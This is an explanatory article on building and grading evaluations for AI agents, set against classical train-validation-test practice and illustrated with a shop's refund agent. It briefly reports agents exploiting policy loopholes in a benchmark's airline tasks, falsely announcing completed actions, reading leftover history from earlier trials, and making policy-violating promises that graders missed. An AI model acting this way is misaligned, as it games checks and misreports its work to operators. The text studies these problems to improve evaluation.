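# Evaluating AI agents during development and after release, compared with train-validation-test practice

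## What are agent evaluation and train-validation-test practice?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, works through a task in many steps and operates other software. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers. In agent evaluation, developers give an agent prepared tasks, record what happens and score the results, both while they build the agent and after they release it. Train-validation-test practice is an older method from machine learning, in which programs derive rules from examples. Researchers divide their examples into three groups, fit models on one, choose between the models on another, and measure the chosen model once on the last. Both practices try to predict how a system will perform on new cases, but they were developed for different kinds of systems, which causes much of the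 difficulty in evaluating agents.

### The agent system

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that use large language models to reason, plan and act. The harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is everything that turns a text-producing model into an agent: the written instructions or prompts, a planner or control loop that chooses the next step, the tools, any memory, and rules for recovering from errors. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a database search. The environment is whatever the tools can read or change.

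Developers usually start with an existing model and spend most of their effort on the harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Mohammadi and colleagues compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. They also distinguish agent evaluation from ordinary software testing, which deals mainly with programs that give the same output for the same input. An agent can handle a request well one time and badly the next with no change to its code.

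### A support agent that handles refunds

Consider an online shop whose support agent handles refunds. Its harness has three parts.

- The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives before each conversation, with the agent's role and the shop's rules.
- The planner breaks a request into steps: identify the customer, find the order, check the rules, ask for confirmation, pay.
- The tools are "look up order", "check policy" and "issue refund". Only "issue refund" changes anything in the environment, so a mistaken call to it costs the shop or the customer money.

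The retail part of *τ-bench* (2024) closely resembles this shop. *τ-bench* is a benchmark, a public set of tests that researchers use to compare systems. Its retail part has a database of orders, a set of tools, a written policy and a second language model that plays the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the retail policy, which could serve almost unchanged as the system prompt for the shop's agent. Under this policy, the agent must establish the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code, even when the customer supplies a user ID. Before changing an order, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit "yes". It may help only one customer per conversation, and it must hand over to a human if and only if the request is outside what its tools can do.

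The example below illustrates the basic vocabulary of agent evaluation. It is adapted from a retail problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One test case: a starting state, an instruction and a criterion of success | The database holds an order for a $989.70 tablet, paid by gift card. The customer wants the money on a Mastercard. Success is a refund to the gift card. |
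| Trial | One attempt by the agent at one task | One complete conversation with this customer |
| Transcript | The full record of a trial (also "trace" or "trajectory") | Every message, every tool call and every result |
| Outcome | The state of the environment when the trial ends | The entries in the shop's refund records |
| Grader | Code, a model or a person that scores a transcript or an outcome | A script that compares the refund records with the correct entry |
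| Eval set | A collection of tasks with their graders | Fifty such cases, including late returns, damaged goods and requests the agent should refuse |

The customer's request conflicts with the policy, which allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. *LedgerAgent* (2026) prints the record of one trial of the original problem. The agent offered to send $989.70 to the Mastercard, and the simulated customer agreed. The harness in that experiment included a gate, a layer of code that checks each proposed change to the database against the policy. The gate blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model, and the trial succeeded. Without the gate, the same model might well have sent the refund to the wrong account. The score for this trial should therefore be credited to the model and harness together, not to the model alone.

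The distinction between transcript and outcome matters because an agent's closing message can be false. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The shop's agent could likewise tell a customer that the money is on its way without having called "issue refund". τ-bench guards against this by checking the database when the conversation ends. According to *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for studying how well graders work, a program compares the database with a known goal state and also checks that the agent told the customer what it had to, such as a price. The retail test set has 115 tasks of this kind. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) tests agents on the telecom, retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark from the same family, with a limit of 30 turns per conversation.

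Anthropic's worked example of a refund task combines several graders, because a database check cannot detect whether the agent was rude. Code checks that the ticket has the status "resolved" and that the refund went through. Another check looks in the transcript for the required tool calls, including an identity check and a refund of at most $100, and a further rule limits the conversation to ten turns. An LLM judge, a language model that scores the transcript against a written rubric, assesses tone using criteria such as whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. People can also act as graders, at greater cost. Because a model's output varies from run to run, developers run several trials of each task.

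All of this is offline evaluation, which uses prepared tasks and no real customers. Online evaluation measures the agent on live traffic.

### Three roles for data

Suppose the same shop wants a classifier, a simpler program that sorts incoming messages into refund requests and everything else. Staff label 10,000 past messages by hand. The developers use 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

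An algorithm fits the classifier to the training set by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, until the answers match the staff's labels as well as possible. A high score on these messages proves little, because a program that merely stored all 8,000 with their labels would score 100% on them and be useless on new messages.

Developers use the validation set to choose among classifiers of different sizes and settings, usually keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on the validation messages. Its score on those messages tends to be slightly better than its true performance. Course notes from Georgia Tech show why with two models that have the same true error rate. If each model's measured error is as likely to fall below the true rate as above it, the lower of the two measurements will be below the true rate 75% of the time, because it is above only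 when both measurements are. Picking the best of many candidates partly rewards luck, and the more candidates there are, the more luck the winner is likely to have had.

The developers run the chosen classifier on the test set once, at the end, to measure its performance, and report the result. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handbook, requires a separate validation set whenever anyone might change the set-up after a first test. In its example, a researcher's new method scores 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for an existing method, and the researcher then thinks of a setting to change. If the researcher changes it and tests again on the same 100 items, those items have started to serve as a validation set.

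Agent developers have adopted the training, validation and test roles with some changes of meaning. They read transcripts from development tasks to edit the harness, use validation tasks only to choose between versions, and hold back test tasks until the final measurement.

Splitting data into training and test sets is nearly as old as machine learning. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace the practice to a collection of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers, which Bill Highleyman and a colleague scanned at Bell Labs in 1959. Highleyman mailed the punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who used 40 of the writers for training and 10 for testing, possibly the first train-test split. Bledsoe's program got about 60% of the characters wrong. The practice became standard in the late 1980s, when shared datasets appeared. David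 Aha opened the UCI repository in 1987, and the speech-recognition dataset TIMIT followed in 1988, already divided into training and test data.

Later competitions set aside secret data used only to measure final performance. In the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, contestants predicted how subscribers would rate films. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Netflix kept about three million ratings secret and used half of them for a running leaderboard. It used the other half, on which contestants had received no feedback, to determine the winner.

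### Why an untouched test set gives an honest estimate

A finished classifier has a true error rate, the share of all future messages it would get wrong. Nobody can observe this rate, but a test can estimate it. If a test message is drawn at random from the same stream as the future messages, the chance that the classifier gets it wrong equals the true error rate. Running 1,000 test messages is then like flipping a biased coin 1,000 times and counting heads. The share of errors in the test will differ a little from the true error rate, but it has no tendency to be too high or too low, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate.

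How large the miss can be follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For m independent test examples, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Call the acceptable risk of a larger miss δ, set the expression equal to δ and solve for ε. The result is the form that appears in Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

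|true error − test error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 1,000 test examples, the right-hand side is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. With 50 examples, it is √(3.69/100), or about 19 points. A classifier that makes 10% errors on 1,000 messages thus has a true error rate between roughly 6% and 14%, but if it makes 10% errors on only 50 messages, the true rate could be as high as 29%. Because m is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The Cambridge handbook's 100 items give a margin of almost 14 points on each score, so a four-point gap between two methods is very weak evidence of which is better.

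The inequality makes no assumption about how the classifier works or how hard the messages are, so its ranges are wider than they need to be. Langford gives an example with 38 errors in 100 examples at 90% confidence. The formula gives a range of 26% to 50%, whereas an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a run of coin flips, gives 30% to 47%. The inequality becomes less precise as errors become rarer. If a classifier makes no errors on 50 examples, a separate bound of ln(1/δ)/m puts its true error rate below about 6% with 95% confidence, compared with 19% from the inequality.

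Choosing between candidates widens the margin. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the best of k candidates, because the choice depended on the data, according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC). The solution is to require all k measurements to be accurate at once, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). For 20 candidates and 1,000 validation messages, the margin grows from 4.3 points to 5.8. The increase is modest, but the new margin covers only candidates that the developers had fixed before they saw any validation results.

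Four conditions stand behind these figures, and agent systems do not meet all of them.

- **The test examples come from the distribution of use.** The formula concerns errors on whatever stream supplied the test messages, so it is informative about next month's customers only if their messages resemble that stream. The draws must also be independent. Langford's illustration is weather forecasting, where consecutive days resemble each other and only well-separated days come close to independent draws.
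- **The system stays fixed.** The true error rate is a property of one particular classifier. If the developers alter it after the test, the measurement describes the old version.
- **Nobody used the test set to choose.** Langford pictures a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples. Richard Duda and Peter Hart already had a name for the breach in their 1973 textbook, "training on the testing data", and Hardt and Recht note that it invalidates the statistical guarantee.
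- **Each example has a settled right answer.** An error is a disagreement between the classifier and a label. The mathematics tolerates inconsistent labels, but the result then measures agreement with the people who did the labelling. If the shop's staff cannot agree on whether "this arrived broken, what now?" is a refund request, a low error rate on such messages shows only that the classifier shares one employee's view.

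## Why does train-validation-test practice not carry over unchanged to agents?

The refund agent does not fully meet any of the four conditions. Unlike the classifier, it also violates two assumptions behind those conditions. Nobody fits it to a training set, and its actions determine what it has to deal with next.

### Editing takes the place of fitting

The shop's developers treat the model as fixed and edit only the harness. Suppose a transcript shows the agent paying a refund before the customer has said "yes". A developer adds a sentence to the prompt, runs the task again and sees it pass. The developer has now used that task as a training example, although nobody labelled it as one. Unless someone decides to create a separate training set, developers can spend months using the same folder of tasks both to decide what to edit and to score the agent.

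Published scores can have the same ambiguity. In November 2025, Anthropic released a system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document that describes the model's tests. It gives a score of 88.9% on the retail part of τ²-bench, achieved with a prompt addition that targeted the model's known failure modes. If the developers had noticed those failures in the benchmark's own tasks, they used the same tasks to guide the addition and to measure its effect.

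The finished model has its own training set, but the shop cannot inspect it or be sure that it contains no test tasks. Developers call the presence of test tasks in training data contamination. Opus 4.5 scored 100% with programming tools on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition, but Anthropic warns in the model's card that contamination may have inflated its results there. Tasks based on the shop's own conversations are less likely to be contaminated than public ones, as long as they stay private.

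### Few tasks, and chosen by hand

Anthropic's guide to evals recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early edits tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. Such a set is sensible for finding faults, but it is not a random sample of customers' requests, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a random sample, does not apply.

Suppose 90% of the shop's requests are routine, and the agent completes 98% of those but only half of the difficult remainder. Its success rate in use is then about 93%. An eval set with 40 difficult tasks and 10 routine ones would give about 60%. Adding 500 tasks in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error but leave the 33-point gap. If the shop knows from its logs how common each kind of request is, it can score each kind separately and weight the results by traffic. The weighted result is still reliable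 only if the difficult tasks resemble difficult requests in general, and tasks drawn from reported failures may not.

Chance also affects an agent's score more than a classifier's. A trained classifier normally gives a message the same label every time, so chance affects its score mainly through which test messages were selected. An agent's score also varies between runs, because the agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

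### Each action changes the next input

The classifier's 1,000 test messages stay the same whatever it answers, but the refund agent's inputs depend on what it has already done. If it looks up the wrong one of a customer's two orders, the policy check returns the rules for the wrong product, the confirmation message contains the wrong amount, and the customer replies with a complaint that a correct agent would not have received.

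Developers cannot test a new version by replaying the customer's side of an old transcript, because the new version may ask different questions. They need a working copy of the shop's systems and a simulated customer. The simulated customer can make mistakes too. For the telecom part of τ²-bench, Anthropic changed the simulated customer's prompt because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly.

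Errors in a chain of steps also compound. If a task takes N steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability p^N. With 30 steps, 98% reliability per step gives a success rate of about 55%, 99% gives 74%, and 95% gives 21%. A team that tested only single steps could measure 98% reliability while almost half of its customers' tasks failed.

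*Less Is More* (2026) studied chatbots that answer questions about program code. With the model Qwen 72B, a tool-using agent got 25.0% of results right, compared with 58.3% for a less agentic design. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. If each step were 90% reliable, compounding errors alone would reduce success to about 60%. Compounding fits these results, but the experiment did not isolate its effect, and the agents had other problems, such as calling tool after tool without getting closer to an answer.

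The formula's weakest assumption is that agents never repair an error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 transcripts of agents that used desktop software and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In the 30-step example, a recovery rate of 54.8% would mean that only 0.9% of steps do lasting damage, which would raise the chance of success from 55% to 76%. A recovery rate of 32.8% would raise it to 67%.

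Models vary considerably in how often they recover from errors. On tasks where all the models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, made errors in 96% of its τ²-bench runs and recovered from 18.7% of its faulty steps.

One uncorrected error often seems to be enough to make an agent fail a task. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These figures do not prove that recovery caused the success, because easy tasks may produce both more recoveries and more completions.

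*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that never repaired its error. Working in a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of other agents. In the median run, the error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The sample shows how errors persist, but it can't show how often agents repair them, because it leaves out the runs in which agents recovered.

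For the shop, the type of error matters as much as the error rate. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it can correct the mistake at the next step, but it may have no way to recover money it sent to the wrong account.

### More than one acceptable outcome

A conversation about a refund can end well in several ways, and a grader written for only one of them will fail the others. The airline part of τ²-bench provided a well-known case. Its policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader expected the agent to refuse such requests. Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule:

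- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification".
- It upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed in that cabin.

Anthropic's guide presents this as a model that "failed" the evaluation but found a better solution for the user. The system card more cautiously describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, which seems the better reading for anyone who runs a business. Suppose the refund agent's policy bars refunds after 30 days but permits exchanges at any time. The agent could exchange a tablet for an identical one, treat the exchange as a new purchase and refund that. This would please the customer but not the shop, and no grader can judge whether the agent acted correctly until the shop has decided what its rule is for. When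 Anthropic reworded the airline policy to rule out every way to get a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes.

Scores changed substantially when Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which addressed the loopholes and other mistakes in set-up and grading. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The older Claude Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead. Because Anthropic corrected everything at once, it is unknown how much of these changes came from the loopholes. Anthropic now advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

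### Changes after release

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers freeze an agent's behaviour when they deploy it, while business rules and unusual cases keep changing. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60, the right answer to every task about a 45-day-old order reverses, and the old tests reward the wrong decision. The agent's behaviour can also change without any edit by the shop, for instance when the model's supplier replaces a version or the payment company changes what "issue refund" returns. The customers change too, and in January many of them are returning gifts that someone else paid for.

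Ordinary machine learning has the same problem, called distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differs from the data used to develop it. The shop's message classifier would face it as soon as the shop began to sell furniture and customers wrote in about missing screws. Teams that run classifiers therefore monitor them and retrain them when performance falls. Most of the other difficulties also have precedents. Recommendation systems influence the clicks that developers later use to train them, a robot's movements determine what its camera sees next, and doctors disagree about the labels on medical images. Agent developers are unusual mainly in facing so many of these problems together, often with only a few dozen tasks and a system they can rewrite in an afternoon.

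### What carries over

Agent developers still need to separate the tasks that guide edits from the tasks that measure them, because the reason for doing so never depended on fitting weights. A score becomes too optimistic whenever information from a test case gets into the system. A developer who reads a transcript and then edits the prompt transfers information just as a training algorithm does. In the extreme case, the developer could write into the system prompt that refunds for $989.70 tablets go to the gift card. The agent would then pass the task with that refund every time, but hardly any other customer would benefit. Real edits are more general, so experiments are needed to find out how much they inflate scores.

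When developers split agent data, they have to keep all trials of a task in the same group. Ten trials of one refund task involve the same customer, order and trap. If a developer studies five of them and measures the agent on the other five, the test mostly repeats what the developer has already seen. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem when they built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover from it. They used 559 errors for training, 228 for validation and 238 for testing, and kept all errors from any one task in the same group.

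### Evaluation as a loop

Train-validation-test practice ends with a score, even when the split is well kept. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) criticises current practice as "open-loop" because, once a team has computed a score, nobody checks whether it is trustworthy and nothing ensures that it changes the agent. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia et al., 2024) proposes a continuous process instead, which the paper's latest version calls evaluation-driven development and operations (EDDOps).

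A multivocal literature review covers "grey" literature, such as company posts and reports, as well as academic papers. One such review classified 134 academic and 27 grey sources by when evaluation took place, what it measured, who or what did the scoring, and whether the results led to changes. Among the academic sources, 125 evaluated agents before deployment, three afterwards and six continuously. Among the grey sources, 12 did so before deployment, four afterwards and 11 continuously. Only 29% of the academic sources used evaluation results to improve the agent, compared with 81% of the grey ones.

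These counts cover only publications, so they are a poor guide to what most teams do. Benchmark researchers often have no deployed agent to monitor, and a company that ignores its evaluations has little reason to write about them.

From the review, Xia and colleagues derived a process with four steps, which would look like this in the shop:

1. The team writes an evaluation plan based on users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's design. It ranks possible failures by risk, so a refund to a stranger's card comes well above a curt reply.
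2. The team turns the plan into test cases. It can start from public benchmarks and add cases from refund specialists and the logs of earlier evaluations. A language model can write cases for situations that are too rare to collect.
3. The team evaluates the agent offline before release and online afterwards. It examines plans and tool results as well as final outcomes, and passes ambiguous or risky cases to a person.
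4. The team acts on the results. Some changes happen while the agent is running, such as switching to another tool when calls keep failing. Larger ones, such as a new planner or a different model, wait for redevelopment. What the team learns goes into new test cases, and the cycle continues.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for finance, with an inner loop for development, an outer loop for production, and live failures that become offline regression tests.

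The loop deals with change after release, which a single final test cannot do, but none of its four steps keeps a set of test tasks separate from development. A team that turns every failure into a test and then edits the agent to pass it will have no untouched tasks left. An agent that updates its memory or switches tools during operation is also no longer quite the system that the team tested. Xia and colleagues warn that too many such adjustments can make an agent unstable.

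The evidence for EDDOps is thin. Xia and colleagues applied the process to one real project, an assistant for Australian tax professionals, but they were involved mostly before deployment. They ran pilot tests in a simulated environment and did not observe the online half of the loop with real users. They also found that the process agreed with three practitioner posts, but they had already cited two of those posts to support its steps. For the accompanying software architecture, they compared it with two earlier designs and checked it against a standard list of software qualities. They did not compare teams that use the loop with teams that do not.

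Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built a version of the proposal on Amazon's cloud platform. An agent can move from draft to production only if it passes set thresholds, and it needs a new evaluation when the last one is too old. They tried the system on six human-resources agents, using 15 single questions, nine longer conversations and mock data. They present the trial as a check of the architecture and don't claim statistical significance.

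The trial still produced a useful warning about thresholds. Agents based on the Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the required 0.70, but only 0.22 in longer conversations. One of these agents also got 80% of its first answers correct, below the stated minimum of 90%, but the published results list it as a pass.

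## How is an eval set for an agent built and graded?

The refund agent's developers have records of its early conversations, including some that went wrong. They want tasks that test whether later versions make the same mistakes. Before writing these tasks, they have to identify the mistakes and agree on what the agent should have done instead.

### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

Victor Moreira, an engineer at LangChain, which sells software for recording and testing agents, recommends reading 20 to 50 real transcripts before building any test infrastructure. An expert, here someone who handles refunds for a living, notes every problem in free text, without preset categories. The team then groups the notes by cause and keeps reading until new transcripts stop producing new groups. Moreira suggests spending 60–80% of all eval effort on this process, a rule of thumb without supporting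 data.

Sorting failures by cause matters because the same symptom can need different repairs. Suppose six transcripts end with a refund of the wrong amount. In two, the prompt does not explain whether the shop refunds postage, so the team needs to edit the prompt. In three, "look up order" returns the price before and after discount in two fields with similar names, and the tool needs a redesign. In the last, the agent had clear instructions and the right figures but subtracted wrongly, so the team probably needs to move the arithmetic into code. Some failures do not come from the agent. Moreira reports that a team at Witan Labs raised its benchmark score from 50% to 73% by fixing one bug in its data extraction.

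The groups also determine what to measure. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) criticises teams that start with ready-made scores for helpfulness or coherence instead of looking at what is breaking. For example, a refund agent could write coherent replies and still pay the wrong account.

### From failures to tasks

A new team can find more material in the checks that staff already make by hand before a release, and in the bug tracker and support queue. Moreira suggests writing about 20 inputs by hand if the agent has no users yet. A language model can help write more, but Husain warns that just asking for 50 test queries produces generic ones. It works better to choose features that seem likely to cause trouble, combine them, and turn each combination into a realistic request. For the shop, one combination might be a gift-card purchase, a delivery 29 days ago, and a customer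 who gives an old zip code.

Anthropic considers a task unambiguous if two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on whether a trial passed. "Help the customer with a late return" would fail this test, because one refund specialist might accept a goodwill voucher and another might call it a breach of policy. The instructions must also include everything the grader will check. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions therefore scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

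Each task also needs a reference solution, a series of actions that passes all its graders. This proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct solution. In Anthropic's experience, a task is usually broken if a strong model fails it in all of 100 trials. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks with emotional customers, the developers replayed reference solutions automatically and reviewed every task by hand. They found that 101 of the 580 tasks (17%) needed correction before inclusion. They also had a person attempt some of the tasks that every model had failed in all trials, and the person completed them using the same kind of tools. A reference solution cannot show that the graders reject bad work, so it is worth running a few deliberately wrong solutions too.

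An eval set should include cases in which the agent should not act. Anthropic learned this while testing web search in its Claude app. A model that searches for everything would score well on a set containing only questions that need a search, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took this further with pairs of tasks that share an instruction but differ in one fact. The agents manage NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership and can carry other rights. In one pair, the user wants to give a token to Bob but keep the roughly $50 in an attached account. The agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the token if the account is unlocked, but stop if it is locked. The researchers accepted a pair only if each task's reference solution failed on the other task, so no fixed routine built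 from those solutions could pass both. Across 15 models, the number of pairs with both tasks solved ranged from 1 to 42 out of 45.

Every trial has to start from a clean environment. If the shop's test database still contains the refund from the previous trial, a careful agent will refuse to issue a second refund and fail the task. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

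### Capability evals and regression evals

The shop will need tasks for two kinds of eval. A capability eval tests the agent on things it mostly cannot do yet, such as splitting a refund between two cards. Its scores should start low, to leave room for improvement. A regression eval tests whether the agent can still do what it did before, so its score should stay near 100% and any fall is a warning. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move it to the regression set.

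A team needs capability tasks to have something to aim at, and regression tasks to notice when it may have broken old functions. Combining them in one score hides both improvements and regressions. A capability set also stops being useful once agents pass nearly all of it. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer work.

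### One refund task in full

The table shows how a complete task for the shop could look. Its policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The date is 15 March. Ana Ruiz has two delivered orders, both paid with the same Visa card: a $64 kettle (3 March) and a $39 toaster (20 January). There are no refunds on record. |
| Simulated customer's instructions | You want your money back for the kettle because it leaks. Give your name and zip code if asked. Accept a refund to your Visa card. |
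| Reference solution | Identify the customer, look up the kettle order, check the policy, offer $64 to the Visa card, wait for a "yes", call "issue refund" once and confirm. |
| Outcome check, by code | The refund records contain exactly one new entry: kettle, $64, Visa card. The orders and customer details are unchanged. |
| Path checks, by code | The customer's name and zip code match the account before "issue refund" runs. No successful call to "issue refund" has another order, amount or account, even if the agent reverses it later. |
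| Questions for an LLM judge | Did the customer agree to this refund before the agent paid it? Did everything the agent said about the rules match the policy? Each answer is "yes", "no" or "unknown". |
| Verdict | The trial passes if every code check passes and both answers are "yes". The team stores each result separately. |
| Paired task | Everything is the same, except that the kettle arrived on 1 February. The trial passes if the agent looks up the order, pays nothing and explains the 30-day limit. |

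The paired task requires a lookup and an explanation because an agent that did nothing would also leave the refund records unchanged. The judge gets each question separately, as Anthropic advises, and can answer "unknown" instead of guessing, in which case the question goes to a person.

Anthropic recommends partial credit, since an agent that identifies the customer and the problem but fails to make the payment is better than one that fails at once. Moreira prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale because graders disagree about neighbouring scores. The shop can store the result of each check, which gives it both a strict pass or fail and a record of how far the agent got.

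### Code, model and human graders

Grading with code is fast, cheap and easy to debug, and it gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge can assess free text, but it costs more and its verdicts vary. Human experts are the slowest, but they set the standard for the other two. Anthropic advises using code where possible, LLM judges where necessary and people sparingly.

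*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automatic graders are wrong. Three experts reviewed the full transcripts of 496 trials from four benchmarks of tool-using agents and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Trials reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 9.8% |
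| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Code | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 30.5% |

The table shows that code and judges can both be wrong often enough to matter. It doesn't show which makes fewer mistakes, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their graders.

Code-based grading wrongly failed trials over punctuation and over parts of the database unrelated to the request. One τ²-bench check searched the agent's final message for the text "1628". The customer had cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the *other* upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check failed it because the expected total of $1,628 included the cancelled flights. In another trial, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without processing either. The benchmark wrongly passed the agent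 because the database had not changed.

Using a language model as a judge can make scores unstable. In LiveMCPBench, a model writes new criteria for each task in every run, and a model then grades against them. In 23 runs of the same agent on the same 95 tasks, reported by Vaghasiya and colleagues, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that range comes from the agent, which also behaved differently each time, and they did not separate its effect from the judge's. A team can at least remove one source of variation by writing the criteria once and reusing them.

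They also built their own benchmark, in which code checks the facts first and a judge assesses only what code cannot. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and all 19 errors came from grading too strictly. This is encouraging, but the tasks were new and the designers wrote them with this method in mind.

The experts spent 89 hours on their review, or almost 11 minutes per trial. At that rate, if the shop ran 50 tasks five times each, grading one round by hand would take about 45 hours. That is too slow to repeat after every prompt change, so human reviewers mostly grade samples and check the other graders.

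### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic advises against requiring the exact sequence of tool calls in the reference solution, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the task's designers did not foresee. If the refund agent checks the policy before it looks up the order, the customer still gets the same refund. A grader that required the reference sequence would fail this trial despite the correct result, and the developers might then waste time changing harmless behavior.

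Grading only the outcome has the opposite weakness. The agent could refund the kettle without establishing who was asking, and the database would still look correct. It could pay the money into a stranger's account, notice, and reverse the payment. It could also promise a refund that the policy forbids and never pay it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the official scores for the airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench miss such promises, because the promises don't change the database. In two baseline runs, a judge found that the agent had said something that violated policy in 15% and 10% of the passing airline trials.

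In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) regraded successful trials from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed this stricter test, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, GPT-5's score fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3. Some of the violations would concern any retailer, such as Mistral-Large-3's arithmetic errors in refund calculations.

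These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Cao and colleagues treated a slightly wrong description of a rule as seriously as a forbidden action. Their judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the agents under test. They checked all 131 flagged airline trials by hand and confirmed about 94–95%, but this measures only the judge's false alarms, not the violations it missed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a higher figure, with at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring τ²-bench trials. However, the most common violation was sending a message and a tool call at the same time, which breaks the benchmark's protocol but may not affect the customer. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, classed only 10.7% of 1,136 passing trials as "Lucky Passes", in which a weak process happened to produce a correct result.

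A path check can list the things that must never happen and leave the rest of the route open. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested this on their NFT tasks by comparing three graders. The simplest checked the final state, the second also compared it with the initial state, and the full grader replayed every transaction and applied rules about forbidden actions.

The researchers planted 1,357 faults in correct solutions. In 254 cases, the altered solution gave another account permission to move a token and later withdrew that permission, so no trace remained at the end. The simplest grader missed all 254 of these, and the second missed 239. The full grader caught all 1,357 faults and accepted all 366 alternative solutions that the researchers had built to be legitimate. The same team wrote the rules and the test cases, so real agents may still find valid solutions that the rules reject.

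Of 3,195 trials by real agents, the final-state grader passed 63 that the full grader failed. This raised a model's overall score by at most 3.1 percentage points, far less than the gaps Cao and colleagues found. The full NFT grader did not assess what agents told the user, whereas many violations in τ-bench were false statements. A blockchain also records every transaction, so the rules could be written entirely in code. The shop can also write its rules for "issue refund" calls in code, but it needs a judge for what the agent says.

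### Checking a judge against human labels

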